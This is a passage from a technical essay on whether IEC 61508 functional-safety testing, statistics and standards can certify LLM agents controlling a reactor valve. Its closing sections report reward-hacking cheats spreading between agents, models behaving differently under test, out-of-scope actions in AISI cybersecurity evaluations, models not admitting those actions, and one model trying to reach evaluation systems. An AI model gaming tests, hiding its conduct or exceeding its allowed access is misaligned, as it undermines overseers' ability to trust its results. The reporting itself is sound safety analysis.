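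The limit would cover the time to produce some output, but that output might not include a decision. If the model reached its last token before giving one, ordinary code would have to shut the valve. The problem is worse when the model runs on a supplier's shared servers, because network delays and other customers' traffic also affect the response time.

### Integration, validation and traceability

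Developers specify integration tests and their pass criteria during design. If they change the software during integration, they must work out which modules the change affects and retest those. An agent's developer can test the model together with its tools and loop in the same way. Deciding what to retest is harder. One new sentence in the prompt could affect any of the agent's decisions, so a cautious developer would have to repeat every test.

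Validation checks the finished software against its safety requirements, mainly by testing. The validation plan lists the input signals with their sequences and values, the expected outputs, and the modes to test, including reasonably foreseeable misuse by operators. Someone other than the developers should validate the software. None of this depends on how the software works inside, so a team can validate an agent that controls a valve by checking the valve's position rather than the agent's wording. Passing a test is weaker evidence that the software meets its requirements if the same input can produce a different action the next time.

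The tests must also show that the software does not perform unintended functions. For the pressure trip, engineers can check this by testing the software and reading its code. A general-purpose model can do so many things that no test plan could rule out all the unintended ones.

Traceability connects these steps. An assessor should be able to trace any piece of code, design or testing back to a safety requirement. A developer can link a requirement to a sentence in the prompt, a limit on a tool and a set of tests. But nobody can say which of the model's weights implement the requirement, so it can't be traced that far.

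*Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software* (2019), a literature review, similarly concluded that the main testing and verification activities in Part 3 remained valid for neural networks, but that most of them needed new techniques.

### What the technique tables say about artificial intelligence

Part 3 has tables that rate techniques at each SIL, and Table A.2, on software architecture, includes artificial intelligence used for fault correction. According to Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a chip maker's blog post, the 2010 edition makes no recommendation for or against this technique at SIL 1 and rates it "not recommended" at SIL 2 and above. A developer can still use a technique with that rating but has to justify it.

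*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) attributes the rating to dynamic reconfiguration, in which software changes its own structure while running, and treats repeated learning as an example. An agent with fixed weights does not learn in this sense, but it comes much closer to dynamic reconfiguration if it saves notes for later batches or writes and runs its own programs.

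Part 7 describes the technique in surprisingly favourable terms. As Analog Devices quotes it, AI may support supervisory actions "in a very efficient way" in diverse channels of a system. *AI at work* (2021) notes the same passage but finds that IEC 61508 does not consider learning systems at all.

The table's entry on AI covers only fault correction, which means working out how to recover from a fault. Engineers often cite it as a rule against AI in general, as Analog Devices does. But an agent that shuts a valve on high pressure is performing the safety function itself, which the entry doesn't cover. The better objection to that agent is that its developer cannot complete the steps above, and this would remain true if IEC deleted the entry.

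In the third edition, Table A.2 still covers software architecture. IEC's list of changes to Part 3 includes no new rating for AI, which suggests but does not confirm that the old one survives. The 2025 draft addresses AI only in its scope, which refers to separate documents. The railway software standard EN 50716 has its own entry for AI and machine learning. According to iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications*, the standard's committee plans to explain that the table does not strictly apply to support tools, and to give examples of AI in areas that are not safety-critical.

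### The same steps for cars and medical devices

Part 6 of ISO 26262 takes nearly the same approach, with methods graded by ASIL. Its coverage measures are also statements, branches and MC/DC, and it highly recommends MC/DC only at ASIL D. IEC 62304 is much less specific. Every class needs software requirements and system tests, classes B and C also need an architecture and unit verification, and only class C needs a detailed design of each unit. The standard has no tables of rated techniques and sets no coverage percentage. A medical manufacturer therefore has more freedom to propose new evidence for a model, but must still divide class B or C software into parts and verify them.

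In 2017, Salay and colleagues examined in detail how well the 2011 edition of ISO 26262 fits machine learning. They counted 75 software techniques in Part 6, of which 34 applied to individual units and the rest to the architecture. They then assessed whether each unit-level technique would work for a machine-learning component. Boundary-value tests and fault injection worked unchanged, since a tester can inject faults by breaking a network's connections or altering its weights. Walk-throughs needed adapting. About 40% of the unit-level techniques, such as the rule against using one variable name for several purposes, did not apply at all. Many of the highly recommended techniques that did apply belonged to the lower ASILs.

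For these counts, Salay and colleagues assumed that machine learning stayed inside single components and that programmers wrote the architecture connecting them. They advised against letting one network handle everything from sensors to steering. An LLM agent that reads the sensors, interprets messages and chooses the valve command is closer to that single network than to a component in a programmed architecture, so 40% is probably too optimistic for it.

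Salay and Czarnecki went further in 2018, listing 83 methods (the extra eight are probably the coding guidelines) and examining what makes a method fail. The scores below are the share of methods that remain usable, with highly recommended methods counted double, averaged over the four ASILs.

| Condition | Verification | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the implementation | 50% | 52% |
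| Specification available, but people cannot interpret the implementation | 26% | 97% |

The second row fits an agent with a narrow, well-specified job. Nearly all of the testing techniques still apply, but three-quarters of the verification techniques no longer do, including inspections and walk-throughs. If the job also lacks a full specification, the figures are at most 26% and 52%, because a technique that fails under one of the two conditions also fails under both. Salay and Czarnecki also drafted replacement clauses, including the decision gate and the partial specification. This changed the question from how many techniques apply to what evidence could replace the missing ones.

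### Would a human operator pass?

Ladkin (2025), in *AI Hallucination Cases*, wrote that none of the people he knew working on the third edition saw any way for a deep neural network to meet Part 3. He counted more than 50 documentation requirements. In an earlier exchange on the same mailing list for safety engineers, Les Chambers wrote that he knew of no prescribed measure for evaluating a language model's safety integrity, and that its behaviour was a mystery even to its creators. Jones (2025) replied "The same can be said about humans" to three of Chambers's points in *Road to Damascus moment in Functional safety engineering*.

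The IEC counts an operator's critical actions as part of the safety-related system, even though nobody has a specification of the operator or measures branch coverage of the operator's brain. Being unreadable is therefore not enough alone to make a component unacceptable.

But operators don't receive a SIL based on Part 3. HSE allows them one failure in ten, or one in a hundred at best, whereas the reactor's trip may miss only one demand in 500. An agent accepted on the same terms would fail 50 times as often as the trip may at the ordinary figure, and five times as often at the best one. Jones's reply supports letting an agent respond to an alarm as one layer among several, but not letting it replace the trip.

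The allowance would also have to be justified by evidence about the agent itself. That evidence could be easier to gather than for a person, because a company can run a model through thousands of simulated alarms. But a hundred plants running the same model could all make the same mistake under the same conditions, whereas operators at different plants tend to make different mistakes.

Jones's stronger point concerned a complaint Chambers had quoted, that developers could defend a safety case's predictions only by appealing to experts' faith in prescribed methods. Jones replied that this sounded like current practice for systems without language models. The IEC largely supports him by describing its own requirements as experience and judgement. If so, engineers should trust certified code somewhat less, but they have no more reason to trust a model. Code also has an advantage that does not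 depend on the standard. When the trip's program fails, an engineer can find the faulty line and correct it. The developer of a model that misreads "hold the feed" can reword the prompt or retrain the model and test again, but cannot confirm from the weights that the cause is gone.

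## Which kinds of nondeterminism matter

An LLM agent may fail a test it passed the day before, which engineers don't expect of a program. People usually blame "nondeterminism", a word that covers four different things: random sampling of tokens, rounding differences in the hardware, unannounced changes by the model's host, and sensitivity to small changes in input. An owner can quickly switch off sampling. Sensitivity to input matters most for safety, and no setting removes it.

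### Random sampling of tokens

Suppose that after a message from the operator, the model assigns a probability of 97% to "shut" and 3% to "hold" (invented figures). A program that samples from these probabilities will pick "hold" about once in 33 times. An owner who runs the model can read the probabilities directly, so the effect is easy to measure.

Setting the temperature to zero removes the randomness from sampling, because the program then always takes the most probable token (greedy decoding). Engineers can instead keep sampling and fix the seed, the number from which the program generates its random draws, so that the same request produces the same draws. A fixed seed makes a bad draw repeatable but no less likely, and, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, it does nothing about numerical effects.

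Neither remedy adds computing time, but greedy decoding may reduce accuracy. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues note in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) that some agents may need a temperature above zero to perform best. They also found that suppliers of reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, did not let customers set the temperature.

### Reproducible inference at temperature zero

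Greedy decoding ought to give the same text every time, and on most servers it does not. The underlying cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1.

Doing the arithmetic inside a language model in a different order shifts the token probabilities slightly. If the two most likely tokens have nearly equal probabilities, their ranking can change, and everything after that token may differ.

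Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 report from an American AI company, showed that the variation comes mostly from changes in batch size, and not from parallel cores finishing their work in an unpredictable order, as many engineers had thought. The same calculation on the same data and the same graphics processor normally gives identical bits. But a server processes many customers' requests together, and its kernels (the small programs that run on the graphics processor) add numbers in an order that depends on the batch size. Other customers' traffic could therefore change a close decision about the feed valve.

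The company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". That difference is harmless, but an agent's output could also vary between "shut" and "hold" if the model gave the two words nearly equal probabilities.

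The fix was to use kernels that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. All 1,000 replies then matched. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, these kernels increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 to 42 seconds.

Later work has mostly tried to reduce this slowdown. The developers of SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, cut the overhead to about 34%, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026). *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request that needed determinism cut the whole batch's throughput by 56%. It proposes generating text at full speed, checking it, and rolling back where the check fails. *CoRun* (2026) instead controls the shape of each batch, which gave 15 to 324% more throughput than batch-invariant kernels. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reduced the time per token to 1.04 to 1.17 times normal, compared with 1.67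 to 10.3 times for the existing deterministic modes. The slowdown is therefore no longer a good reason to go without reproducible inference.

It is less certain that a "deterministic" mode is actually deterministic. Servers also vary how they split a long prompt and when they reuse stored intermediate results. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested four deterministic configurations of SGLang and vLLM, another serving program. On a Llama model, three of them matched in every comparison. On a Gemma model, all four had mismatches in every type of test, and one matched in only 3 of 384 comparisons between reading a text at once and generating it token by token. The tests compared the model's raw scores bit by bit, so many of these mismatches would not have changed the chosen token.

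Qin and colleagues then built an engine with a machine-checked proof that batching, prompt splitting and storage cannot affect the scores. Its results matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, but it runs slower than the ordinary modes. This looks like R3 evidence, the highest grade on IEC 61508's scale of rigour, although the proof assumes that the compiler is correct. The evidence covers only repeatability, because an engine that always gave the wrong answer, or never finished, could satisfy their definition.

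The guarantee also applies to only one configuration. Thinking Machines Lab notes that a different graphics processor or software version may change the result. A plant that replaces a failed processor with a newer one would have to repeat its comparisons.

### Silent changes by the host

A company that hosts a model can replace its weights, compress them, edit hidden instructions or update the serving software while keeping the model's name. A customer who sends the same request can then get a different answer. There is little research on how agents change over time. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 262 papers on validating such systems and classed only 14 as mainly about whether validation holds over time.

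An owner could look for changes by replaying a fixed set of requests every night. On an ordinary server, batch effects would hide small changes. The most common of the 80 Feynman replies appeared only 78 times in 1,000, so the owner would learn little from seeing a new reply the next morning. With reproducible inference, a single different bit in the scores would show that something had changed.

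Running a private, frozen copy of the model removes the problem, but the owner must then obtain the weights and maintain the hardware.

### Small changes of input

A model that always gives the same answer to the same text can still answer differently when the text changes slightly. This is not strictly nondeterminism, but it looks like it to an operator who thinks she has given the same order twice. Training encourages the model to treat paraphrases alike but does not guarantee that it will.

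Rabanser and colleagues had a language model rewrite task instructions the way people type, with typos and abbreviations. They divided an agent's accuracy on the rewritten tasks by its accuracy on the originals. Their 15 agents scored between 0.76 and 0.96, according to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, so the worst agent's accuracy fell by about a quarter. Because the ratio compares averages, an agent would still score 1 if the rewriting made it fail ten tasks it had passed and pass ten it had failed.

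In a plant, this sensitivity matters more than rounding because the agent almost never receives exactly the same input twice. The time, the pressure and the agent's notes differ from one batch to the next. A guarantee of the same output for the same input therefore covers very few of the situations the agent will face.

The owner can reduce the sensitivity by narrowing the input, for example by giving operators four buttons instead of a text box, but this gives up the free language that was a reason for using the model. Narrowing the agent's actions may also help. Rewording did little harm to most leading models on τ-bench, a simulated customer service job with a fixed set of tools, but it harmed several models much more on GAIA, a set of open-ended research questions. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a short list of valid actions limits the damage a misreading can do.

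### A repeatable agent with a dangerous fault

Suppose the owner has removed sampling, batch effects and host changes, and engineers send the reactor agent each of three messages three times, leaving the rest of the context unchanged.

| Operator's message | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Correct command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Stop the feed" | Shut valve | Shut valve | Shut valve | Shut valve |
| "Shut off the feed" | Shut valve | Shut valve | Shut valve | Shut valve |
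| "Hold the feed" | Leave open | Leave open | Leave open | Shut valve |

This agent is perfectly repeatable, and it would have passed every test if the engineers had left out the third message. It would then leave the valve open every time on a shift where operators habitually say "hold the feed", even if they repeated the order.

An agent that sampled its tokens might misread the phrase 30% of the time, so an operator who repeated the order would face two misreadings in a row only 9% of the time. For this fault, removing the randomness makes operation more dangerous, although it makes the fault much easier to reproduce.

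Real failures may often be repeatable. Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* describes tests on business tasks in which retries gave the same wrong answer and models from rival laboratories failed the same tasks in the same way. Toloka sells data for training and testing AI, so it has an interest in this diagnosis. If the diagnosis is right, even a second model from another supplier would be a poor check on the first.

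### Tests, deadlines and fault analysis

Functional safety requires determinism so that tests are repeatable, response time is bounded, and engineers can reproduce fault analyses. Fixed weights and greedy decoding do not guarantee any of these on a shared server.

If the server is also deterministic, one test run is enough to establish what the agent does on one exact input. Mirto and colleagues argue that without a deterministic server, engineers must define how much variation is acceptable instead of expecting an exact result. Rabanser and colleagues give an example of such a criterion, success on at least 95% of runs. That would allow one failure in 20, whereas the reactor's trip may miss only one demand in 500. Demonstrating a failure rate that low takes far more runs.

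Determinism does not bound the response time, because a busy server still takes longer over each token. Rabanser and colleagues measured how much the resources an agent used, such as time, money and calls to other software, varied over five runs of the same task. For each resource they divided the standard deviation by the mean, averaged these ratios, and converted the average a into a score:

score = e⁻ᵃ

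The agents scored from 0.68 to 0.81, which corresponds to a typical spread of 39% of the mean at the lowest score and 21% at the highest. These figures cover only successful runs, so they omit runs that got stuck. For a trip, only the slowest run matters, so even a deterministic agent needs a token limit, dedicated hardware and fallback code.

Determinism helps fault analysis most. After an overfeed, engineers can replay the logged context, see the same wrong command, and change one phrase or reading at a time until the error disappears. This requires a complete log, including the agent's notes, every tool output, and the versions of the model and server software. If the log also includes the seed, engineers can replay a sampled run exactly, so greedy decoding isn't strictly necessary. Replay can identify the words that triggered the error, but not the cause in the weights.

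### Between random and systematic failure

All four effects, including random sampling, count as systematic under IEC 61508. Even the batch effect has a definite cause. It resembles a timing bug in conventional software that appears only under heavy load, which engineers already class as systematic. If a memory chip corrupted a weight, that would be a random hardware failure and would belong in the ordinary hardware calculation.

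To the plant, however, the agent's errors look random because the inputs vary. Let P(x) be the probability that input x arrives when the agent has to act, and q(x) the probability that the agent gets x wrong. Its failure probability is then

p = Σ P(x) q(x), summed over all inputs x.

For a repeatable agent, the probability q(x) of failing on input x is always 0 or 1. Sampling allows values in between, but the overall failure probability p can be the same either way. Suppose agent A always misreads the same 1% of orders, while agent B has an independent 1% chance of misreading an order on each attempt. Both have p = 1%. If the operator gives each order twice in the same words, both attempts fail for 1% of orders with A and 0.01% with B. Multiplying the two attempts' failure probabilities, as in a layer of protection analysis, gives the correct rate for B but underestimates A's by a factor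 of 100.

Engineers still have good reason to treat the errors statistically. If the agent is frozen and the mix of inputs is stable, p has a fixed value, and engineers can estimate it by testing the agent on a sample of real inputs. They also have little choice, since they cannot review the weights. Rabanser and colleagues add that software reliability engineering began with counting defects and estimating failure rates, and developed formal frameworks later.

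The same team argues that the classical definition of reliability, the probability of working without failure for a stated period under stated conditions, does not yet transfer to agents. For a general-purpose agent, nobody has agreed on what counts as a failure, the possible demands are open-ended, and the operating conditions drift as software, data and users change. Two further objections apply to safety work. Operators in an emergency may write messages unlike any in the ordinary logs, so a sample from normal batches gives the wrong P(x). An attacker can also choose x, so a dangerous input cannot be discounted for being rare.

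These objections are much weaker when the reactor agent controls the batch and an independent trip protects against its failures. The feed valve's position and the temperature setpoint define a failure, the plant's logs supply realistic inputs, and the owner can freeze the software. A measured rate would be a better estimate of how often the agent will place a demand on the trip than the invented 0.5 a year. The objections are much stronger when the agent is the trip, because the demands on it are then emergencies, and the plant has few records of those. In that case, the IEC's view that the probability of systematic failures generally cannot be quantified seems right.

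### Has reliability kept pace with capability?

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton based their study on ideas from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and May 2026, on the 165 GAIA tasks and 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, leaving out 24 in which other researchers had found errors. Each agent attempted each task five times. The team also reworded the instructions, changed data formats, made a fifth of tool calls fail, and asked each agent afterwards how confident it was. A language model judged whether the agents had broken any rules and how serious the violations were.

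The study has twelve metrics in four groups. All run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Group | Metric | Range across 15 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome on each run | 0.55–0.87 |
| | Same mix of actions | 0.77–0.90 |
| | Same order of actions | 0.58–0.78 |
| | Similar use of resources | 0.68–0.81 |
| Robustness | Accuracy kept when tools fail | 0.81–1.00 |
| | Accuracy kept when data formats change | 0.82–1.00 |
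| | Accuracy kept when instructions are reworded | 0.76–0.96 |
| Predictability | Stated confidence matches success rate | 0.36–0.93 |
| | Confidence separates successes from failures (0.5 is chance) | 0.54–0.75 |
| | Brier score, which combines both | 0.43–0.84 |
| Safety | Share of tasks with no rule broken | 0.67–0.99 |
| | Mildness of violations | 0.39–0.88 |

Outcome consistency for a task is (2s − 1)², where s is the share of runs that succeed. With five runs, a task scores 1 if all succeed or all fail, but only 0.36 if four succeed. The misreading of "hold the feed" would also score 1. The least accurate agent, which solved 17% of tasks, scored 0.80, about the same as an agent that solved 79%. This formula corrects an earlier version that gave zero to any task with mixed results, so the range of 30% to 75% that *New Paper* (Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan) gave for this metric is out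 of date.

The team set the temperature to zero in the models where it could, so variation in those models came from rounding, batching and the host. The reasoning models kept their default settings, so some of their variation may be ordinary sampling. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to solve a task.

Over 24 months, accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability, an average of the first three groups, improved only slightly. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and close to zero on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The average excludes safety because a mean can hide rare disasters. Safety improved, with fewer violations in the newest models, but wrong charges and refunds remained common.

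The apparent size of the gap depends on the scale. Between the least and the most accurate agent, the error rate falls from 83% to 20%, or about three-quarters, while the shortfall from perfect reliability falls from 0.31 to 0.15, or about half. Reliability therefore improves, but more slowly than accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that a straight-line projection of their trend would reach perfect reliability in three years. They don't expect this, because they think each tenfold reduction in unreliability will be about as hard as the last. They think an agent working alone in a high-stakes job needs 99.9 to 99.999% accuracy before its unpredictability stops mattering. As failure probabilities, those figures range from the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3 to the strictest end of SIL 4.

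Neither benchmark resembles a chemical plant, and models released after May 2026 may do better. The most troubling result for the reactor is that the agents' stated confidence separated successes from failures poorly. With the best agent in the study, a randomly chosen success had higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure only about three times in four. An owner would need a more reliable signal to let the agent act when it is sure and call an operator when it is not.

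## How much testing would show a low failure rate

Suppose the owner wants the agent to replace the reactor's trip, which is allowed to miss at most one demand in 500. Engineers could put the agent through simulated emergencies and count how often it fails to shut the feed valve. A perfect score in 100 emergencies would not show that the agent meets this limit, because an agent that misses one in 50 would still get that score 13% of the time.

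### The rule of three

Let p be the probability that the agent fails on a demand. If the demands are independent, the agent gets through n of them without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher p is, the less likely a long clean run becomes. Statisticians usually rule out any p that would make the run less than 5% likely, so the limit is where

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and therefore

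p ≈ 3/n.

Completing n trials without a failure supports a failure probability below about 3/n at 95% confidence. The 95% means that an agent with a failure probability at or above that limit would pass the test at most one time in 20. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. The rule also works for failures per hour, with hours of operation in place of trials.

The trip must handle 3/0.002 = 1,500 emergencies without a failure. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives the corresponding figures for the upper limit of each SIL.

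| SIL | Failure-free demands (PFD) | Failure-free hours (PFH) | The same hours in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 300,000 | 34 |
| 2 | 300 | 3 million | 340 |
| 3 | 3,000 | 30 million | 3,400 |
| 4 | 30,000 | 300 million | 34,000 |

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) includes a version of the standard's table in which every 95% figure is ten times higher. These figures correspond to the lower limit of each SIL. The arithmetic is right in both versions, so an assessor who hears "we ran 300 tests for SIL 2" should ask which limit the developer meant.

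An agent also has to be much better than its target to have a good chance of passing. If its true failure probability were 0.001, half the trip's limit, it would get through 1,500 emergencies without failing only 22% of the time. At 0.0002, it would pass 74% of the time.

### After a failure

If the agent fails once in n trials, the 95% upper limit on its failure probability rises from 3/n to about 4.74/n. With one failure in 1,500 emergencies, the limit is about 0.0032, or one in 316, which is too high for the trip. Showing that the agent meets SILs 1 to 4 with one failure takes about 47, 474, 4,740 and 47,400 demands, and for SIL 1 in continuous mode it takes 54 years of operation instead of 34.

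Engineers have to choose the number of permitted failures before testing starts. Suppose they plan 1,500 emergencies, see one failure, and extend the test to 2,370, hoping to see no more. An agent whose failure rate is exactly at the limit would pass this procedure 7.6% of the time, so they could no longer claim 95% confidence.

These figures also assume that the engineers leave the fault in place, but in practice they would reword the prompt or retrain the model. Daniels and Tudor hold that any change restarts the count unless the developer can justify keeping the earlier data. The reason, according to *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993), is that a repair can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse that fault could make the program. A team that finds and fixes ten faults, one at a time, over 1,500 emergencies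 has therefore tested eleven different agents, each on only some of those emergencies.

### The limits papers of 1993

Two papers from 1993 showed why testing cannot show that a system meets the strictest targets. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli at NASA, uses a typical aviation requirement as its example: a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this requirement would fail about once in 10¹⁰ hours, so engineers testing one copy would expect to wait 1.1 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, they would still expect to wait 114 years.

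At the time, some researchers hoped that reliability growth models would reduce the testing time needed. These models use the times between failures, as developers find and fix bugs, to predict how reliable the program has become. Butler and Finelli fitted one to a program whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after one fix to 0.0008 after six. It predicted that developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target, and that finding the last one would take 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini saw the same diminishing returns in a command and control system. Total testing time was 22 times the program's current mean time to failure after 40 failures, and 70 times after 130. Faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so each later fix takes longer to find and improves the program less.

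They also calculated that an observer with no prior beliefs who sees a program run for t₀ hours without a failure should assign a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) to another t hours without one. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has a 50% chance of running for another 1,000 without one. For the same chance of running for a billion hours without a failure, it would first need a billion hours of failure-free testing.

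The reactor's trip is far easier to test. Butler and Finelli identified an exception for systems that rarely receive an input in service but that engineers can test quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system with ten inputs per second needs 1.14 million years of testing, but one with a single input per month needs only 16 days. They set the exception aside because flight controls receive inputs often, but it applies to a trip, which might face one demand a year. If each simulated emergency takes ten minutes, 1,500 of them take 250 hours.

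An agent that only controls the batch, with a separate trip behind it, has a modest target too. The standards do not let an owner claim a dangerous failure rate below about 10⁻⁵ per hour for an ordinary control system, so more than about 34 years of failure-free operation would not support a stronger claim. A company with 34 similar reactors could accumulate those years of operation in one calendar year. In both roles, getting enough operating time is a smaller obstacle than ensuring that the runs meet the assumptions behind the formula.

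### Annex D and "proven in use"

Annex D in Part 7 of IEC 61508 applies the same statistics to "proven in use" software, meaning existing software that a company wants to accept on its operating record. The 2010 edition recommends the approach particularly for operating systems, libraries and compilers. In *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, Ladkin (2015) took this recommendation as clear evidence that the annex needed revising.

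Ladkin and Littlewood give the example of a client who has logs of 100 million failure-free hours for an operating system and wants to claim SIL 3. A single trial must be defined as a full run from start-up to shut-down, and its input is everything the operating system receives during that run, including the timing. Such a sequence will almost never occur twice, so nobody can show that future inputs will follow the same distribution as the logged ones. An LLM agent has the same problem because it almost never receives the same context twice. A supplier's record of billions of successful chats is even weaker evidence of how an agent would perform at the reactor, because hardly any of those chats came from people running a reactor.

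According to Genorma's standards listing *IEC 61508-7 ED3*, the third edition revises the annex, with new wording, explanations and examples on "proven in use". The listed changes do not mention AI.

Some engineers would drop the method. Daniels and Tudor argue that it makes unwarranted assumptions about software and gives overly optimistic failure rates, and they note that the aviation software standard DO-178C does not accept it. But Ladkin (2015) notes in *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure* that assessors have used it successfully on protection systems in British nuclear plants. The method suits those systems well because many of them return to the same initial state after each demand.

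### What prior evidence can add

Conservative Bayesian inference partly makes up for the shortage of test data. Assessors combine the test results with what they already believe about the system from its design and development, then assume the worst case consistent with those beliefs. Ladkin and Littlewood cite work of this kind that combines operating history with evidence that a program has no faults. The resulting predictions are more practical but still conservative.

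Suppose that before any testing the assessors are confident to degree θ that the agent's failure probability is at most 0.0002, ten times better than the trip requires. The least favourable belief consistent with this puts probability θ on exactly 0.0002 and the remaining 1 − θ just above 0.002. After n failure-free demands, their confidence that the agent meets the target is then at least

θ(0.9998)ⁿ / [θ(0.9998)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(0.998)ⁿ].

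| Prior confidence θ | Failure-free demands needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 50% | about 1,630 |
| 80% | about 865 |
| 90% | about 415 |

Assessors who start at 50% need slightly more than the 1,500 demands of the simple rule, because they are asking for 95% confidence in the agent itself and not only in the test. Those who start at 90% can use almost three-quarters fewer demands, but they need a good reason for the 90%.

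A developer's past success is one possible reason for confidence before testing. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a development method has succeeded on all n earlier products, an observer who started out knowing nothing about the method should expect the next success with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). Nine successes out of nine give 10/11, or 91%. But each success means a product reached a failure probability of 0.0002 per demand, which takes about 15,000 failure-free demands to show, and the new agent would have to be similar enough to the other nine products. No developer of language models is likely to have such a record. Reviews and proofs can supply some of the prior confidence for ordinary code, but most of these methods don't work on a model's weights.

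### Realistic inputs and independent trials

The formula is valid only if each test is a random draw from the demands the agent will face. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the test inputs must follow the same distribution as future use, and that a very similar one is not enough. Their example is software with a hidden maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. That combination is missing from the maintainers' logs. If it occasionally occurs in a new plant, the software will fail there despite its excellent record. They also describe a developer who assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer nearby, and the program soon stopped working properly. The reactor agent could also depend on something nobody has noticed, such as an outside clock or a search tool.

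A plant has few records of real emergencies, so engineers have to write most of the test cases. The 3/n limit then applies to the kind of emergencies they write, and they must show that real emergencies are similar.

Repeating tests adds less evidence than it seems to. Suppose engineers write 50 emergencies and run each one 30 times, for 1,500 runs. If the agent always responds the same way to the same emergency, the last 29 runs of each add no information. The engineers have only 50 independent trials, which support a failure probability below 6%. That is low enough for SIL 1 but 30 times too high for the trip. Sampling at a higher temperature would make the runs differ but would not add any new emergencies.

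Each trial must also start from the same initial state, as Ladkin stresses. The system can still use memory within a trial, as in Ladkin and Littlewood's example of a controller that stores recent temperatures to detect a rapid rise. Engineers can therefore treat a whole batch as one trial if they clear the agent's context and notes before the next batch. If the agent keeps its notes, an early mistake can affect every later batch.

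Agents that read each other's records can also pass on bad behaviour. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on six models. When the shared record was empty, 33% of agents in the first round cheated to pass the visible tests, compared with 94% of agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted. The effect persisted when agents moved to a new problem with an empty record, where 70% of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. A thousand runs with a shared log could therefore amount to far fewer than a thousand independent trials. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) lists two open problems, deriving failure bounds from dependent runs and keeping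 such bounds valid as conditions drift after deployment.

Software's failure probability can change over time even if its code doesn't. Daniels and Tudor describe a program that mishandles 29 February. If started on 1 March 2016, it would run for 35,040 hours without a failure and then fail on 29 February 2020. An agent could similarly fail after months without a failure if its notes gradually grew too long to fit in its context.

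### Who decides what counts as a failure

The statistics are valid only if every failure is detected. Ladkin imagines a blind observer who draws balls from an urn and guesses their colour. Even if every ball is white, the observer reports half of them as black, and drawing more balls does not correct this.

Failures are fairly easy to detect for the feed valve, because a program can compare the valve's position with the simulated pressure. Detection is harder if the agent also advises operators, because someone must judge whether the advice was dangerous. With thousands of runs, the judge will often be another language model, as it was when Rabanser and colleagues scored rule violations. If the judge catches 80% of failures at random, engineers can compensate by running 1,500/0.8 = 1,875 trials. But more trials do not help if the judge always overlooks one kind of failure, perhaps because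 it also misreads "hold the feed".

Audits of cheating on cybersecurity tests show how uncertain such counts can be. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) cites earlier audits that found cheating in 0.3% of logs and 3.4% of successful runs, while its own audit found cheating in 37.1% of passes. The audits covered different models and set-ups, so the judges are not the only reason for the gap, but an owner who relied on either earlier figure would have been badly misled.

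### Behaviour that changes under test

A relief valve behaves the same on a test bench as on a vessel, but an agent may behave differently in a simulation than in operation. The text it reads may contain signs of the simulation, such as suspiciously round readings or the same date in every run. If the agent is more careful when it sees these signs, the tests don't measure its probability of failure in operation, however many are run.

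Agents can also exploit a test. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a July 2026 study by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), looked for out-of-scope or rule-breaking actions in AISI's cybersecurity tests and found that every model it examined attempted some. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives the rates as 12.6% of runs for GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss cases. When asked afterwards, the models did not reliably admit what they had done. In one test that was impossible to solve because of a set-up error, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own evaluation systems. The equivalent on the reactor would be an agent that edits the simulator to lower the simulated pressure and leaves the valve open.

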